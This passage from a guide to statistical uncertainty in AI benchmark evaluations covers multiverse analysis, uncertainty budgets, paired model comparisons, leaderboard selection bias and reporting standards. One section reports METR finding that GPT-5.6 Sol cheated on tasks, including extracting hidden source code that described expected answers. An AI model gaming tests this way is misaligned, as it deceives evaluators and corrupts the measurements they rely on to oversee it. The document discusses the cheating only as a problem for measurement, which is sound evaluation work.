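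The first study had 180 combinations, of which 120 were consistent. Only seven of those gave a p-value below 0.05. In the second study, 88 of 210 did. The full set of results also showed which decisions mattered. In the second study, counting the women with one partner as being in a relationship usually removed the effect, while the rules for excluding participants made little difference.

Steegen et al. recommend removing influential choices where possible, for example by wording the question about relationships more clearly. An AI evaluator who finds that the score depends on the extraction rule can also change the prompt to request one exact answer format. Fixing the choice in advance prevents the evaluator from picking the option with the best result, but the chosen option may still be arbitrary, and readers won't see what results the other options would have given.

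A multiverse analysis takes little compute when all the decisions come after the run. An evaluator with three extraction rules, three ways to treat unreadable answers and two ways to average over subjects can calculate all 18 scores from one set of saved replies. Varying the prompt or harness requires new runs, so it's usually practical to include only a few of those decisions.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

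The choice of scoring rule had a very large effect when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

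METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
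|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment measures something different. Counting cheating as failure is appropriate if only honest solutions matter, but it underestimates what the model could do honestly if it sometimes cheated on tasks it could have solved. Discarding the attempts with cheating assumes that the remaining ones are representative, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes the tests by any means.

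METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This is a reasonable use of outside evidence, although the benchmark scores came from the model's developer. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, clearer instructions could lead to fewer disputed attempts and bring the three estimates closer together.

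### Choices in the statistical model

A horizon also depends on the curve that METR fits to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), published in March, examines this choice and several others. The standard curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each model, using about 230 tasks and typically eight attempts at each.

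The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which can raise the 50% horizon for the strongest models. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

This also means that the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol may not bound its horizon. Counting all cheating attempts as failures and then as successes would give worst-case bounds for a simple success rate. But since more successes can lower a horizon, some mixture of honest successes and failures might give a value outside the range.

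The next table shows Opus 4.6's 50% horizon under some of METR's alternatives. "Adjusted" means that METR tried to correct for errors in the task lengths, which are noisy because they come from a few people's times or a researcher's estimate. METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate what it would be without any error.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
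|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Standard curve, adjusted | 7 h 38 min |
| Same slope β for every model, adjusted | 7 h 51 min |
| Weibull curve, adjusted | 6 h 49 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only, adjusted | 5 h 20 min |

All the alternatives in the table give a lower horizon than the standard analysis, so its estimate of 12 hours is at the top of the range. The adjustment for task lengths is especially uncertain. METR roughly estimates that it would lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. Most reasonable alternatives stay within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of analysis.

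The results also show why a multiverse analysis combines the options instead of changing one at a time. METR's figures imply that using the same slope for every model lowers the horizon by about 30%, while adjusting the standard curve for errors in task length lowers it by 36%. If these effects were independent, making both changes would give a horizon of about 5.3 hours. It actually gives 7 hours 51 minutes, because the two changes partly correct the same problem.

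Data can help an evaluator choose between some of the options. METR fitted each type of curve with one family of similar tasks left out, then checked how well the curve predicted the results on that family. The type with the same slope for every model predicted best. This kind of test can't determine how to score cheating, because that depends on what the horizon should describe.

### Why a range of choices is not a confidence interval

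Nobody can say how often a multiverse range would contain the true value, because its ends depend on which options the analyst included. Adding an extreme option, for example, widens the range. Collecting more data doesn't reliably narrow it. If one extraction rule gives a score 5 percentage points higher than another, the gap will still be about 5 points with ten times as many items.

The share of combinations that support a conclusion isn't a probability, so the seven significant results out of 120 don't mean the claimed effect has a 6% chance of being real. All 120 analyses used answers from the same group of women, and including several near-copies of one option would have changed the share without adding evidence. Steegen et al. stress that the method doesn't produce a single value for the strength of the evidence. They suggest averaging the p-values as a possible first step towards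 a summary, but this makes sense only when all the options seem plausible.

A range of estimates also leaves out sampling error. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, but the confidence interval for that estimate extends down to 5 hours. An evaluator should choose the main options before seeing the results and report a confidence interval for each, or at least for the options that give the lowest and highest estimates. If the options measure different things, as METR's three treatments of cheating do, the average of their estimates has no useful meaning.

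### Turning a judgement into an allowance

Sometimes the evaluator has no alternative results to calculate but knows roughly how large an effect could be. For example, all runs may have used one type of machine, and published experiments on similar benchmarks may suggest that hardware rarely shifts a score by more than 3 points. An *allowance* converts this knowledge into a standard error.

Scientists and engineers routinely bound the effect of factors they did not vary. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (JCGM, 2008) distinguishes two ways to evaluate a source of uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses statistical analysis of repeated observations, as a pilot study does. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as earlier measurements, a manufacturer's specifications or general experience. Both produce a standard deviation, and the evaluator combines the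 standard deviations in the same way regardless of type.

Suppose the evaluator is sure that an effect lies between −a and +a, with no reason to favour any value in between. The variance is then the average of x² over that range:

(1/2a) ∫ x² dx from −a to a = a²/3.

The standard deviation is therefore a/√3. NIST gives the same rule. With other beliefs, the same limits lead to a different allowance.

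| What the evaluator believes about the effect | Allowance | If a = 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly within ±a, no value favoured | a/√3 | 1.73 |
| Certainly within ±a, values near zero more likely (triangular distribution) | a/√6 | 1.22 |
| 95% likely to be within ±a (normal distribution) | a/1.96 | 1.53 |
| 50% likely to be within ±a (normal distribution) | 1.48a | 4.44 |

"Within 3 points" can mean a standard error of 1.2 or 4.4, depending on how sure the evaluator is, so the report should state both the limits and the confidence in them.

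JCGM points out that an allowance can be as reliable as a measurement when the measurement rests on few observations. For normally distributed data, a standard deviation estimated from n observations has a relative error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 24% for ten prompts and 50% for three. A well-informed judgement of how much results vary between prompts could easily be more accurate than an estimate from a three-prompt pilot.

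### An invented uncertainty budget

An *uncertainty budget* lists every source of error with its size and origin. In this invented example, a model scores 62% on 500 items. In a pilot, scores varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the main run used one prompt. The evaluator never varied the hardware but believes its effect is within 3 points in either direction.

| Source | Basis | Standard error (points) | Variance (squared points) |
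|---|---|---|---|
| Items and rerun noise | Usual formula | 2.17 | 4.71 |
| Prompt | Pilot | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Hardware | Allowance of ±3 points | 1.73 | 3.00 |
| Total | Square root of the summed variances | 3.16 | 9.96 |

Adding errors in quadrature means taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The 95% interval now runs from about 56% to 68%, which is 6.2 points on each side of the score, compared with 4.3 points for the usual standard error alone.

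The budget also shows where more work would help. Doubling the number of items would reduce the total standard error to 2.76 points. Testing the hardware enough to show that its effect is within 1 point would reduce it to 2.70, possibly with much less work. JCGM advises getting more data whenever an allowance based only on limits makes up a significant part of the total.

The evaluator has to avoid counting the same effect twice. The usual standard error already includes rerun noise, so the budget doesn't need a separate line for it. If the prompts in the pilot had run on different machines, the 1.5 points would also include some of the hardware effect, and a full hardware allowance would be too large.

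Evaluators should fix known mistakes, such as an extraction rule that misreads German numbers, rather than widen the interval to allow for them. An uncertainty budget also cannot include an effect that nobody has recognised.

### When adding in quadrature gives the wrong answer

Adding in quadrature assumes that the errors are independent. When two errors u₁ and u₂ have a correlation of ρ, the combined variance is

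u₁² + u₂² + 2ρu₁u₂.

Suppose the evaluator in the example also has to allow 3 points either way for the time limit. A slow machine uses more of the available time, so a run that loses points to hardware will probably lose points to the time limit as well. If the two errors were independent, they would combine to a standard error of 2.45 points, and the total standard error would be 3.60. If they were perfectly correlated, they would add up to 3.46 points, and the total would be 4.35. When the correlation is unknown, adding the two allowances directly is the cautious choice.

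Quadrature also assumes that each factor has the same effect whatever the other settings are. This assumption fails when factors interact, for example when higher reasoning effort helps only with a long reply limit. The evaluator can then make one allowance for the combination instead of a separate one for each factor.

Errors with a known direction cause a different problem. Suppose the evaluator wants to know the model's score without a memory limit, and believes that the limit cost between 0 and 6 points. An interval centred on the measured 62% would be in the wrong place. There are three reasonable ways to report the result:

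- *Correct the score.* The midpoint of the expected loss is 3 points, so the corrected score is 65%. The loss could differ from the midpoint by up to 3 points, which gives the same allowance of 1.73 as before. The interval is 65% plus or minus 6.2 points, or about 59% to 71%. JCGM suggests this kind of correction when the limits are not symmetrical around the estimate.
- *Extend the interval on one side.* Items and prompts together have a standard error of 2.64 points. The evaluator can extend the interval by 1.96 of these standard errors in each direction, then add the maximum loss of 6 points at the top. The result is about 57% to 73%, and doesn't depend on where the loss lies between 0 and 6.
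- *Report only a lower limit.* Since the memory limit can't have raised the score, a lower limit needs no allowance for it. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the score would be at least 57.7%, which is 1.645 standard errors below 62%.

Corrections become more important as the number of such factors grows. Suppose five settings each lower the score by between 0 and 2 points, independently of one another. The expected total loss is 5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3. An evaluator who entered each one as "plus or minus 2 points" would get a combined standard error of 2.6 points, centred on zero loss. The interval would be twice as wide as necessary and centred 5 points too low.

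### Estimating hidden variation from several evaluators

When several evaluators test the same model independently, their results differ because of everything they did differently, including factors none of them thought to list. If the results vary more than their standard errors predict, the excess measures this hidden variation.

Suppose three evaluators report scores of 58%, 63% and 66%, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The variance of the three scores is 16.3 squared points, of which sampling error accounts for 1.5², or 2.25. The remaining 14.1 corresponds to a hidden standard deviation of about 3.8 points. If these evaluators are typical, a reader who sees only one of the scores should treat its standard error as about 4.0 points, not 1.5.

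Because the pilot used only three prompts, this estimate is very uncertain. If the results are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 25 points, so the printed error bars are too narrow, but it's unclear by how much.

The calculation above assumes that each evaluator drew different items. If all three used the same benchmark, an easy or hard draw of items affects their scores equally and can't explain any difference between them. JCGM says more generally that a predicted spread should include only the sources of error that could contribute to the observed one. With a shared benchmark, the evaluator should therefore subtract only the rerun noise.

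This matters most when the results are close together. Suppose the scores were 61%, 62% and 64%, which have a variance of 2.33. Subtracting the full 2.25 leaves almost nothing, so the evaluators would seem to have no hidden differences. If half of the 2.25 comes from rerun noise and the three evaluators used the same items, only 1.13 should be subtracted, and the hidden standard deviation is 1.1 points. The error from the shared draw of items still affects the average of the three scores, and adding more evaluators won't reduce it.

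### What happened when three institutes ran the same tests

A pilot exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) provides the clearest evidence on differences between government evaluators. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The table shows their scores in per cent. SQuAD2.0 uses an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

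| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after joint debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but their first results differed by 6.5 points. The institutes shared their code and logs, read transcripts together, and traced the differences to how they extracted answers and their limits on reply length. After Singapore updated its result, the standard deviation between the three scores fell from 3.4 to 0.9 points.

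The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points. The reported margins match the usual standard error for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, so they include variation from which questions were sampled. Both institutes used the same benchmark, so that variation can't explain the gap, and chance is a less likely explanation than it would seem from the margins.

The differences on SQuAD2.0 were deliberate. The British and Singaporean institutes gave basic instructions, while the American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt. This produced a gap of 9.4 points, more than 20 times the printed margins. Debugging couldn't remove the gap, because each score is correct for the amount of elicitation used. The Network therefore reported the distribution of scores across these strategies. It also discussed registering methods before testing so that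 evaluators can reach comparable conclusions.

Later joint exercises provide less evidence of this kind. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes one that examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. In the agent exercise that followed, Singapore ran the main tests of data leakage and fraud centrally, and the other participants helped with translation and checked the results in their languages. A difference between two languages in that exercise could come from the model, the translation or the people who marked the answers. The exercise doesn't show how much two institutes' results would differ if each ran the whole test.

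### Agreement can hide a shared bias

Evaluators can share a bias, just as a panel of judge models can. Write each evaluator's result as

result = true score + shared bias + own error.

The shared bias is the same in every result, so the spread between evaluators reflects only their own errors.

Such biases can come from the benchmark itself. In the agent exercise, one Intercode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues report that this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent needed a file from the internet that opened normally in a web browser but could not be reached from the virtual machine, and both agents failed all ten times. Every institute that used the same task with the wrong file name, or the same restricted network, would record similar failures, so their results would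 agree.

Aligning methods can also turn separate errors into a shared one. If all three institutes had adopted a reply limit that was too short for GSM8K, their scores would have moved closer together but been too low. The spread after alignment is therefore weak evidence of how close the results are to the truth. To show hidden variation fairly, evaluators should keep and publish the scores they had before they compared methods.

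Evaluators can find a bias they share only if at least one of them changes something they have in common. That evaluator could write a new harness, test the same skill with a different benchmark, or have people solve a sample of the tasks in the same environment. A person who tries to open "encrypt.txt" will discover the mistake in seconds.

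## Deciding whether one model scores higher than another

Readers of an evaluation often want to know which of two models did better, rather than how accurate each score is. The gap between two scores can be more reliable than either score, because subtracting one from the other cancels any error that affects both models equally. But an error that affects them differently remains, and it can be larger than the gap.

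### Which errors cancel

Each model's score is the sum of four parts:

score(A) = true(A) + shared + specific(A) + noise(A)

score(B) = true(B) + shared + specific(B) + noise(B)

"Shared" is the effect that the configuration has on both models, "specific" is any further effect it has on one of them, and "noise" covers the choice of items and rerun noise. Subtracting gives

score(A) − score(B) = true(A) − true(B) + specific(A) − specific(B) + noise(A) − noise(B).

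Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes any error they share, whatever its size. If mistakes in the answer key lower both scores by 3 points, the difference between them is unaffected. Effects specific to each model, which are the interaction between model and configuration, remain. If these effects vary independently for each model across prompts, with a standard deviation of τ, then comparing the models under a single prompt adds 2τ² to the variance of the difference.

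Errors cancel fully only if both models lose the same number of points. If a random 5% of each model's requests fail and are scored as wrong, true scores of 80% and 70% become 76% and 66.5%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.5. Both models must also be run with the same configuration. If two published scores come from different prompts, the difference between them includes both prompt effects in full.

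### Comparing models on the same items

Item difficulty is also partly shared, since a hard set of items lowers both scores. To make use of this, Miller recommends pairing, which means subtracting the two models' results on each item and calculating the standard error from those differences. An equivalent formula is

SE(paired) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B) ),

where r is the correlation between the models' results across items. Without pairing, the evaluator has to leave out the last term. In an invented comparison on 1,000 items, model A scores 80% and model B 76%, with a correlation of 0.34. The standard error of the 4-point gap is 1.85 points without pairing and 1.5 with it.

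Pairing works well for models of similar strength, which are the hardest to separate. Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy also tend to do similarly on individual questions.

One of Miller's worked examples understates the benefit of pairing. It assumes that each model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, with a correlation of 0.5 between models and no rerun noise. Miller says that pairing then cuts the variance by a third, but by the formula above, the reduction is half. Correcting this lowers the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap from 969 to about 730.

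Averaging several answers per item can reduce rerun noise, which pairing can't remove because each model's randomness is independent of the other's. With 198 items and the slip corrected, Miller's method gives a smallest detectable gap of about 13 points with one answer per item and about 7 points with ten.

Counting wins across benchmarks can mislead without these standard errors. In another invented example from Miller, one model leads by 2.5 points on MATH but trails by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test. Only the difference on MATH is statistically significant. MATH has 5,000 questions, HumanEval has 164, and MGSM's 2,500 are translations of 250. The evidence is therefore weaker for the model that wins two of the three benchmarks.

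### An invented 4-point gap

The paired standard error of 1.5 points still leaves out the interaction between models and prompts. Suppose a pilot study found that each model's specific prompt effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With V prompts, the standard error of the gap is

SE(gap) = √( 1.5² + 2 × 1.5² / V ).

The table shows the result if the evaluator divides the 1,000 items among the prompts and gives both models the same prompt on each item.

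| Prompts | Standard error of the gap (points) | 95% interval for the 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | −1.1 to 9.1 |
| 2 | 2.12 | −0.2 to 8.2 |
| 3 | 1.94 | 0.2 to 7.8 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 0.5 to 7.5 |
| 20 | 1.57 | 0.9 to 7.1 |

With one prompt, the interval includes zero, so neither model is clearly ahead. Model A is clearly ahead when the evaluator uses five prompts, which takes no extra calls. Adding many more prompts would help little, because the error from items and reruns stays at 1.5 points.

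These figures depend on using the same prompts for both models. If each model had its own randomly chosen prompt instead of sharing one, and prompts also had an effect common to both models with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error would rise from 2.60 to 3.84 points.

### How large a hidden bias would change the answer

The interval for five prompts covers items, reruns and prompts, but the evaluator may not have tested the hardware, the provider or the harness. A *tipping point* is the size an unmeasured bias must reach to overturn a conclusion. Suppose some untested factor favoured model A by b points, so that the true gap is 4 − b. The lead stops being significant when b exceeds

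4 − 1.96 × 1.77 = 0.5 points.

Above 4 points, the corrected scores put model B ahead, and above about 7.5 points B's lead would itself be significant.

To judge whether such biases are plausible, the evaluator needs to know how much a factor changes the gap between models. This can be much less than it changes either model's score. Romanou and colleagues report results detailed enough to make this comparison for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The table gives each model's average score over six benchmarks for the original questions and for five of the 15 changes.

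| Change to the questions | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 74.0% | 4.7 |
| Random runs of extra spaces | 72.2% | 69.5% | 2.7 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 76.8% | 73.2% | 3.6 |
| Spaces at both ends | 80.1% | 74.8% | 5.3 |
| Typing errors | 74.4% | 64.7% | 9.7 |
| Paraphrase with new sentence structure | 78.3% | 68.3% | 10.0 |

All 15 changes moved the lead by at least 0.6 points, and four moved it by more than 4, but none put GPT-5 ahead. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smallest shifts may be noise. GPT-5 lost similar amounts under unrelated changes. If a difference in how its runs were set up caused those losses, the comparison would have a hidden bias of several points, which averaging over more changes wouldn't have removed.

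Harness effects can be even larger. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview in two harnesses, and Devstral-2 led by 32.1 points in one and 0.5 points in the other. In Anthropic's experiment, memory limits moved one Claude model's score by 6 points, but such an effect would change the gap between two models only by the amount that it differs between them.

Given these measurements, a tipping point of 0.5 points is too low for much confidence in model A's lead unless the evaluator has checked the main untested factors. A bias above 4 points would be unsurprising if the models ran in different harnesses, but it is less likely if both ran in the same harness on the same machines.

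Researchers who run observational studies use the same reasoning and call it sensitivity analysis. They can't assign people to smoke, for example, so they ask how strong a hidden difference between smokers and non-smokers would have to be to explain the results. If smokers got lung cancer nine times as often, a hidden trait could explain the whole excess only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The calculation shows how large a difference critics would have to find, but not whether one exists.

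An AI evaluator can test most suspected factors by experiment, which is an advantage over the epidemiologist. If the tipping point is 0.5 points and the two models ran through different providers, the next step is to rerun both models through one provider, or to run each model through both providers.

### Neighbouring models on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials from Terminal-Bench 2.0, covering 17 models in six harnesses. The leaderboard's intervals, which account only for variation between reruns, separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing's wider intervals, which include a model-by-harness standard deviation of 3.5 points, separated none. Messing estimated that standard deviation from runs with matching settings.

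A standard deviation of 3.5 points in each model's score gives a standard deviation of 4.9 points in the gap between two models. With a single harness, the gap would have to exceed 9.7 points to make it clear which model scores higher on average, even with unlimited tasks and reruns. Averaging over six harnesses would lower that threshold to about 4 points. If model-by-harness effects follow a normal distribution, a model with a true average lead of 2 points would trail its rival in about a third of harnesses.

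Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. If the scores have equal and independent errors, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 2.8 times its standard error, but a gap of 1.96 times its standard error is enough for significance. An interval for the gap itself is therefore a better test. Here, though, the harness term alone is so large that a lead of a few points still wouldn't be significant.

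The result also depends on what the ranking should describe. A company that will use only one harness can leave out the harness term when it ranks models on that harness, and may find a clear winner among models that Messing's intervals don't separate. The result also applies only to models next to each other in the ranking, so the benchmark may still separate the first model from the last.

### How often a small change alters a ranking

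Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models on each benchmark before and after each change to the questions. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change of order among the six models, including a swap between two with almost equal scores, so it doesn't mean that rankings are mostly arbitrary. If each of the five neighbouring pairs had an independent 18% chance of swapping places, at least one swap would occur 63% of the time.

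Averaging over benchmarks makes the order more stable. In a calculation from the detailed results for prompts without worked examples, only six of the 15 changes alter the order of the six models' average scores. In four of those six changes, only Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B swap places, and they start 1.7 points apart. Close scores therefore explain much of the 63%.

Changing a prompt's formatting can do more than reorder models with nearly equal scores. Putting quotation marks at both ends of the prompt lowered Qwen-8B's average by 16.5 points and Qwen-4B's by 7.2, so the larger model went from 2.8 points ahead to 6.5 behind. Rank correlations show how much the order of all six models changed. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0.83 is the lowest value possible if no model moves more than one place. The average was 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for added line breaks,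 so on some benchmarks at least one model must have moved more than one place. Extra spaces around punctuation gave 0.91, which is consistent with one or two swaps between neighbours per benchmark.

Romanou and colleagues didn't repeat the original condition, so they can't say how often the ranking would have changed if the questions had stayed the same. Some of the changes in ranking may also come from replies that lacked the required answer tag. A count of altered rankings is hard to interpret without a repeat run and a check for missing tags. Reporting how far each gap between models' scores moved, with a standard error, would show which models really changed places.

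### How picking the best run turns noise into bias

Suppose an evaluator tests ten equally good configurations, and the measured scores vary around the true one with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Reporting only the best score therefore overstates the model's performance by an average of 3.1 points. This bias grows as more configurations are tested, reaching 4 points with 27.

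If the configurations' true scores differ, part of the gain is real. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and measurement noise has one of 1.3, so the observed scores again have a standard deviation of about 2. The best of ten still looks 3.1 points better than average, of which about 1.7 points would remain on a fresh test and 1.4 would disappear.

Unequal selection biases a comparison. If one developer reports the best of ten equally good runs and another reports its only run, the first developer has an expected advantage of 3.1 points, six times the tipping point in the example above.

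In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's rating. In the first three months of 2025, they tracked 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

To see how much selecting the best-scoring submission could raise a rating, researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

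The ratings of Meta's variants are not public, so outsiders cannot calculate how much Meta gained. Simulations don't establish the amount either, because Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary but about 50 points for 20 in their detailed account. The researchers also disclose that many of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Messing estimated how much noise alone would be expected to raise the score from publishing the best of 27 equally good variants. The table shows this gain in points on the Elo rating scale, where a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of matches.

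| Method of scoring matches | In the sample of 4,676 matches | With 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judge models, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

The sample has a median of 163 matches per model, whereas models first appear on the live leaderboard with a median of 3,464 votes. Messing's headline figure of 56 points applies to a single judge model in the small sample. For the real Arena, where people vote, the projected gain is about 10 points. That is enough to overtake a close rival, but it suggests that noise alone couldn't have given Meta a large advantage. Real differences between the 27 variants could have added more.

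With one judge and one prompt, the gain falls only from 56 to 41 points as votes accumulate, because more votes don't remove the effects of that particular judge and prompt. Averaging over judges and prompts leaves much less noise to exploit.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every variant's rating and limit the number of private tests, for example to three at a time. Publishing all the ratings would let readers estimate the selection effect.

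### One configuration for all models, or the best for each

An evaluator can give every model the same configuration or look for each model's best configuration, and this choice can decide which model scores higher. Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview were nearly tied when both used the R2E-Gym harness, but Devstral-2 leads by 29.1 points when each model uses the harness in which it scored higher.

Testing models in the same configuration cancels the errors they share and prevents one model from getting more tuning than another. It also suits a company that wants to swap models inside an existing product. But the configuration may still favour one model. R2E-Gym, for example, may favour DeepSWE-preview, which was trained in it, whereas Bjarnason and colleagues chose nano-agent because none of the models had been trained in it.

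Separate configurations are better for finding out what each model can do, since a model may score below its ability with a badly matched prompt or harness. They are also better for advising a buyer who will tune whichever model they choose. However, differences in the evaluator's effort can then look like differences between models, particularly when a developer tunes its own model carefully and runs its competitors' models with default settings.

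Trying the same number of configurations for each model doesn't fully remove the bias from comparing their best scores. Suppose an evaluator tries ten configurations for each of two equally good models, and luck makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point for the first model and 3 for the second. On average, the best scores will be too high by 1.5 and 4.6 points, so the second model will appear to lead by 3.1. Testing each model's chosen configuration on fresh items removes the part of this bias that comes from luck in the original runs.

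For a general ranking, a common set of several configurations is the better default, because it averages over interactions between model and configuration and treats all models alike. For a claim about the most a model can do, the evaluator should tune each model with an equal budget and test each model's best configuration on new items. If money allows, it's worth doing both. If model A leads under both methods, the ranking doesn't depend on the choice between them. If the order changes, the evaluator should report both results and say which kind of user each applies to.

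## Reporting the result and checking someone else's report

A table of scores usually has room for one number and one margin per model. That is too little to show which sources of error the evaluator measured, which they bounded and which they never examined. A *results statement* of seven short entries can cover all three.

### A results statement for an invented agent

In this invented example, an evaluator gave Model A 400 software faults to repair and had it attempt each one once under each of five prompts. The model succeeded in 1,240 of the 2,000 attempts, or 62.0%. The table compares a full statement of this result with a poor one.

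| Entry | Full statement | Poor version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | How often Model A repairs faults like these in one attempt, with the settings below, averaged over prompts that developers would write | Model A fixes real-world software faults better than Model B |
| Score | 62.0% | 62.0%, against 59.1% for Model B |
| 95% interval | 57.6% to 66.4%, counting the choice of tasks, the choice of prompts and rerun noise | ±1.2 points |
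| Errors of known direction | Up to 3 points too low: 60 attempts ended in service errors and count as failures. Up to 1 point too high: in 20 successful attempts, the agent had found a published repair | Not mentioned |
| Fixed settings | Model version of 3 March, harness version 2.3, high reasoning effort, default temperature, 4 GB of memory guaranteed with a kill limit of 12 GB, 60 minutes per attempt, open internet, developer's own service | "Standard settings" |
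| How the evaluator chose them | Tried three harness settings on 40 other tasks and fixed the prompts before the first scored run | Not mentioned |
| Never examined | Other harnesses, processor type, changes to the service during the week of the runs | Not mentioned |

The two intervals differ because the poor one counts only the variation between attempts at the same task. If the variance between attempts is 0.08, the standard error is √(0.08/2,000), or 0.63 points, which gives the margin of 1.2. The full interval also includes a variance of 0.156 between tasks, which raises the standard error to 2.07 points. In a pilot, the standard deviation between prompts was 2 points, so using five prompts contributes a standard error of 0.89 points. The combined standard error is 2.26 points, which gives a margin of 4.4.

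The errors of known direction have their own line because each can move the score only one way. Allowing for both errors puts the score between 61% and 65%, and widening that range by the 4.4-point margin at each end gives about 57% to 69%.

Someone who read only the poor version would expect another 400 faults to give nearly the same score. The evaluator copied Model B's score from the website of its developer, who had used a different harness, but this reader would still conclude that Model A is better because its lead of 2.9 points is more than twice the margin. A company might infer from the words "real-world" and "standard settings" that Model A would do as well in its own product, which may have less memory or no internet access.

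### What official guidance asks for

NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying any claims, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. NIST took comments on the draft until the end of March 2026 and doesn't appear to have published a final version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited the initial draft in July.

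NIST acknowledges in the draft that the statistical analysis may leave out prompt format and the task environment, and that changes in them "may introduce random or systematic variations". Researchers at Princeton University quote this passage in their comment on the draft and want evaluators to vary these factors deliberately and report how the score changes.

The Princeton researchers also ask for reports of how much results vary between runs of the same task. One agent with a 70% success rate may always fail the same 30% of tasks, which a company can assign to people, while another may fail unpredictably on any task. Five runs per task measure this only roughly, because a task with a 70% chance of success will succeed all five times 17% of the time and look perfectly reliable. The researchers add that a claim should state whether a person will supervise the agent, because 90% accuracy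 may be good enough with supervision but inadequate without it.

The EU has a code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and those who sign it make commitments about their evaluations. Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets three standards:

- *Internal validity*: the result is as accurate as possible for the test setting.
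- *External validity*: the result is a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test.
- *Reproducibility*: other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The Code's glossary suggests ways to show internal validity, such as using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance, disclosing the test environment's settings and repeating the evaluation under different conditions. These are examples, so the Code does not require a particular interval or list of factors to vary.

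Several of the Code's commitments address errors that make a model look less capable than it is. Developers must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. They must also give evaluation teams enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the results, and enough computing power for reruns.

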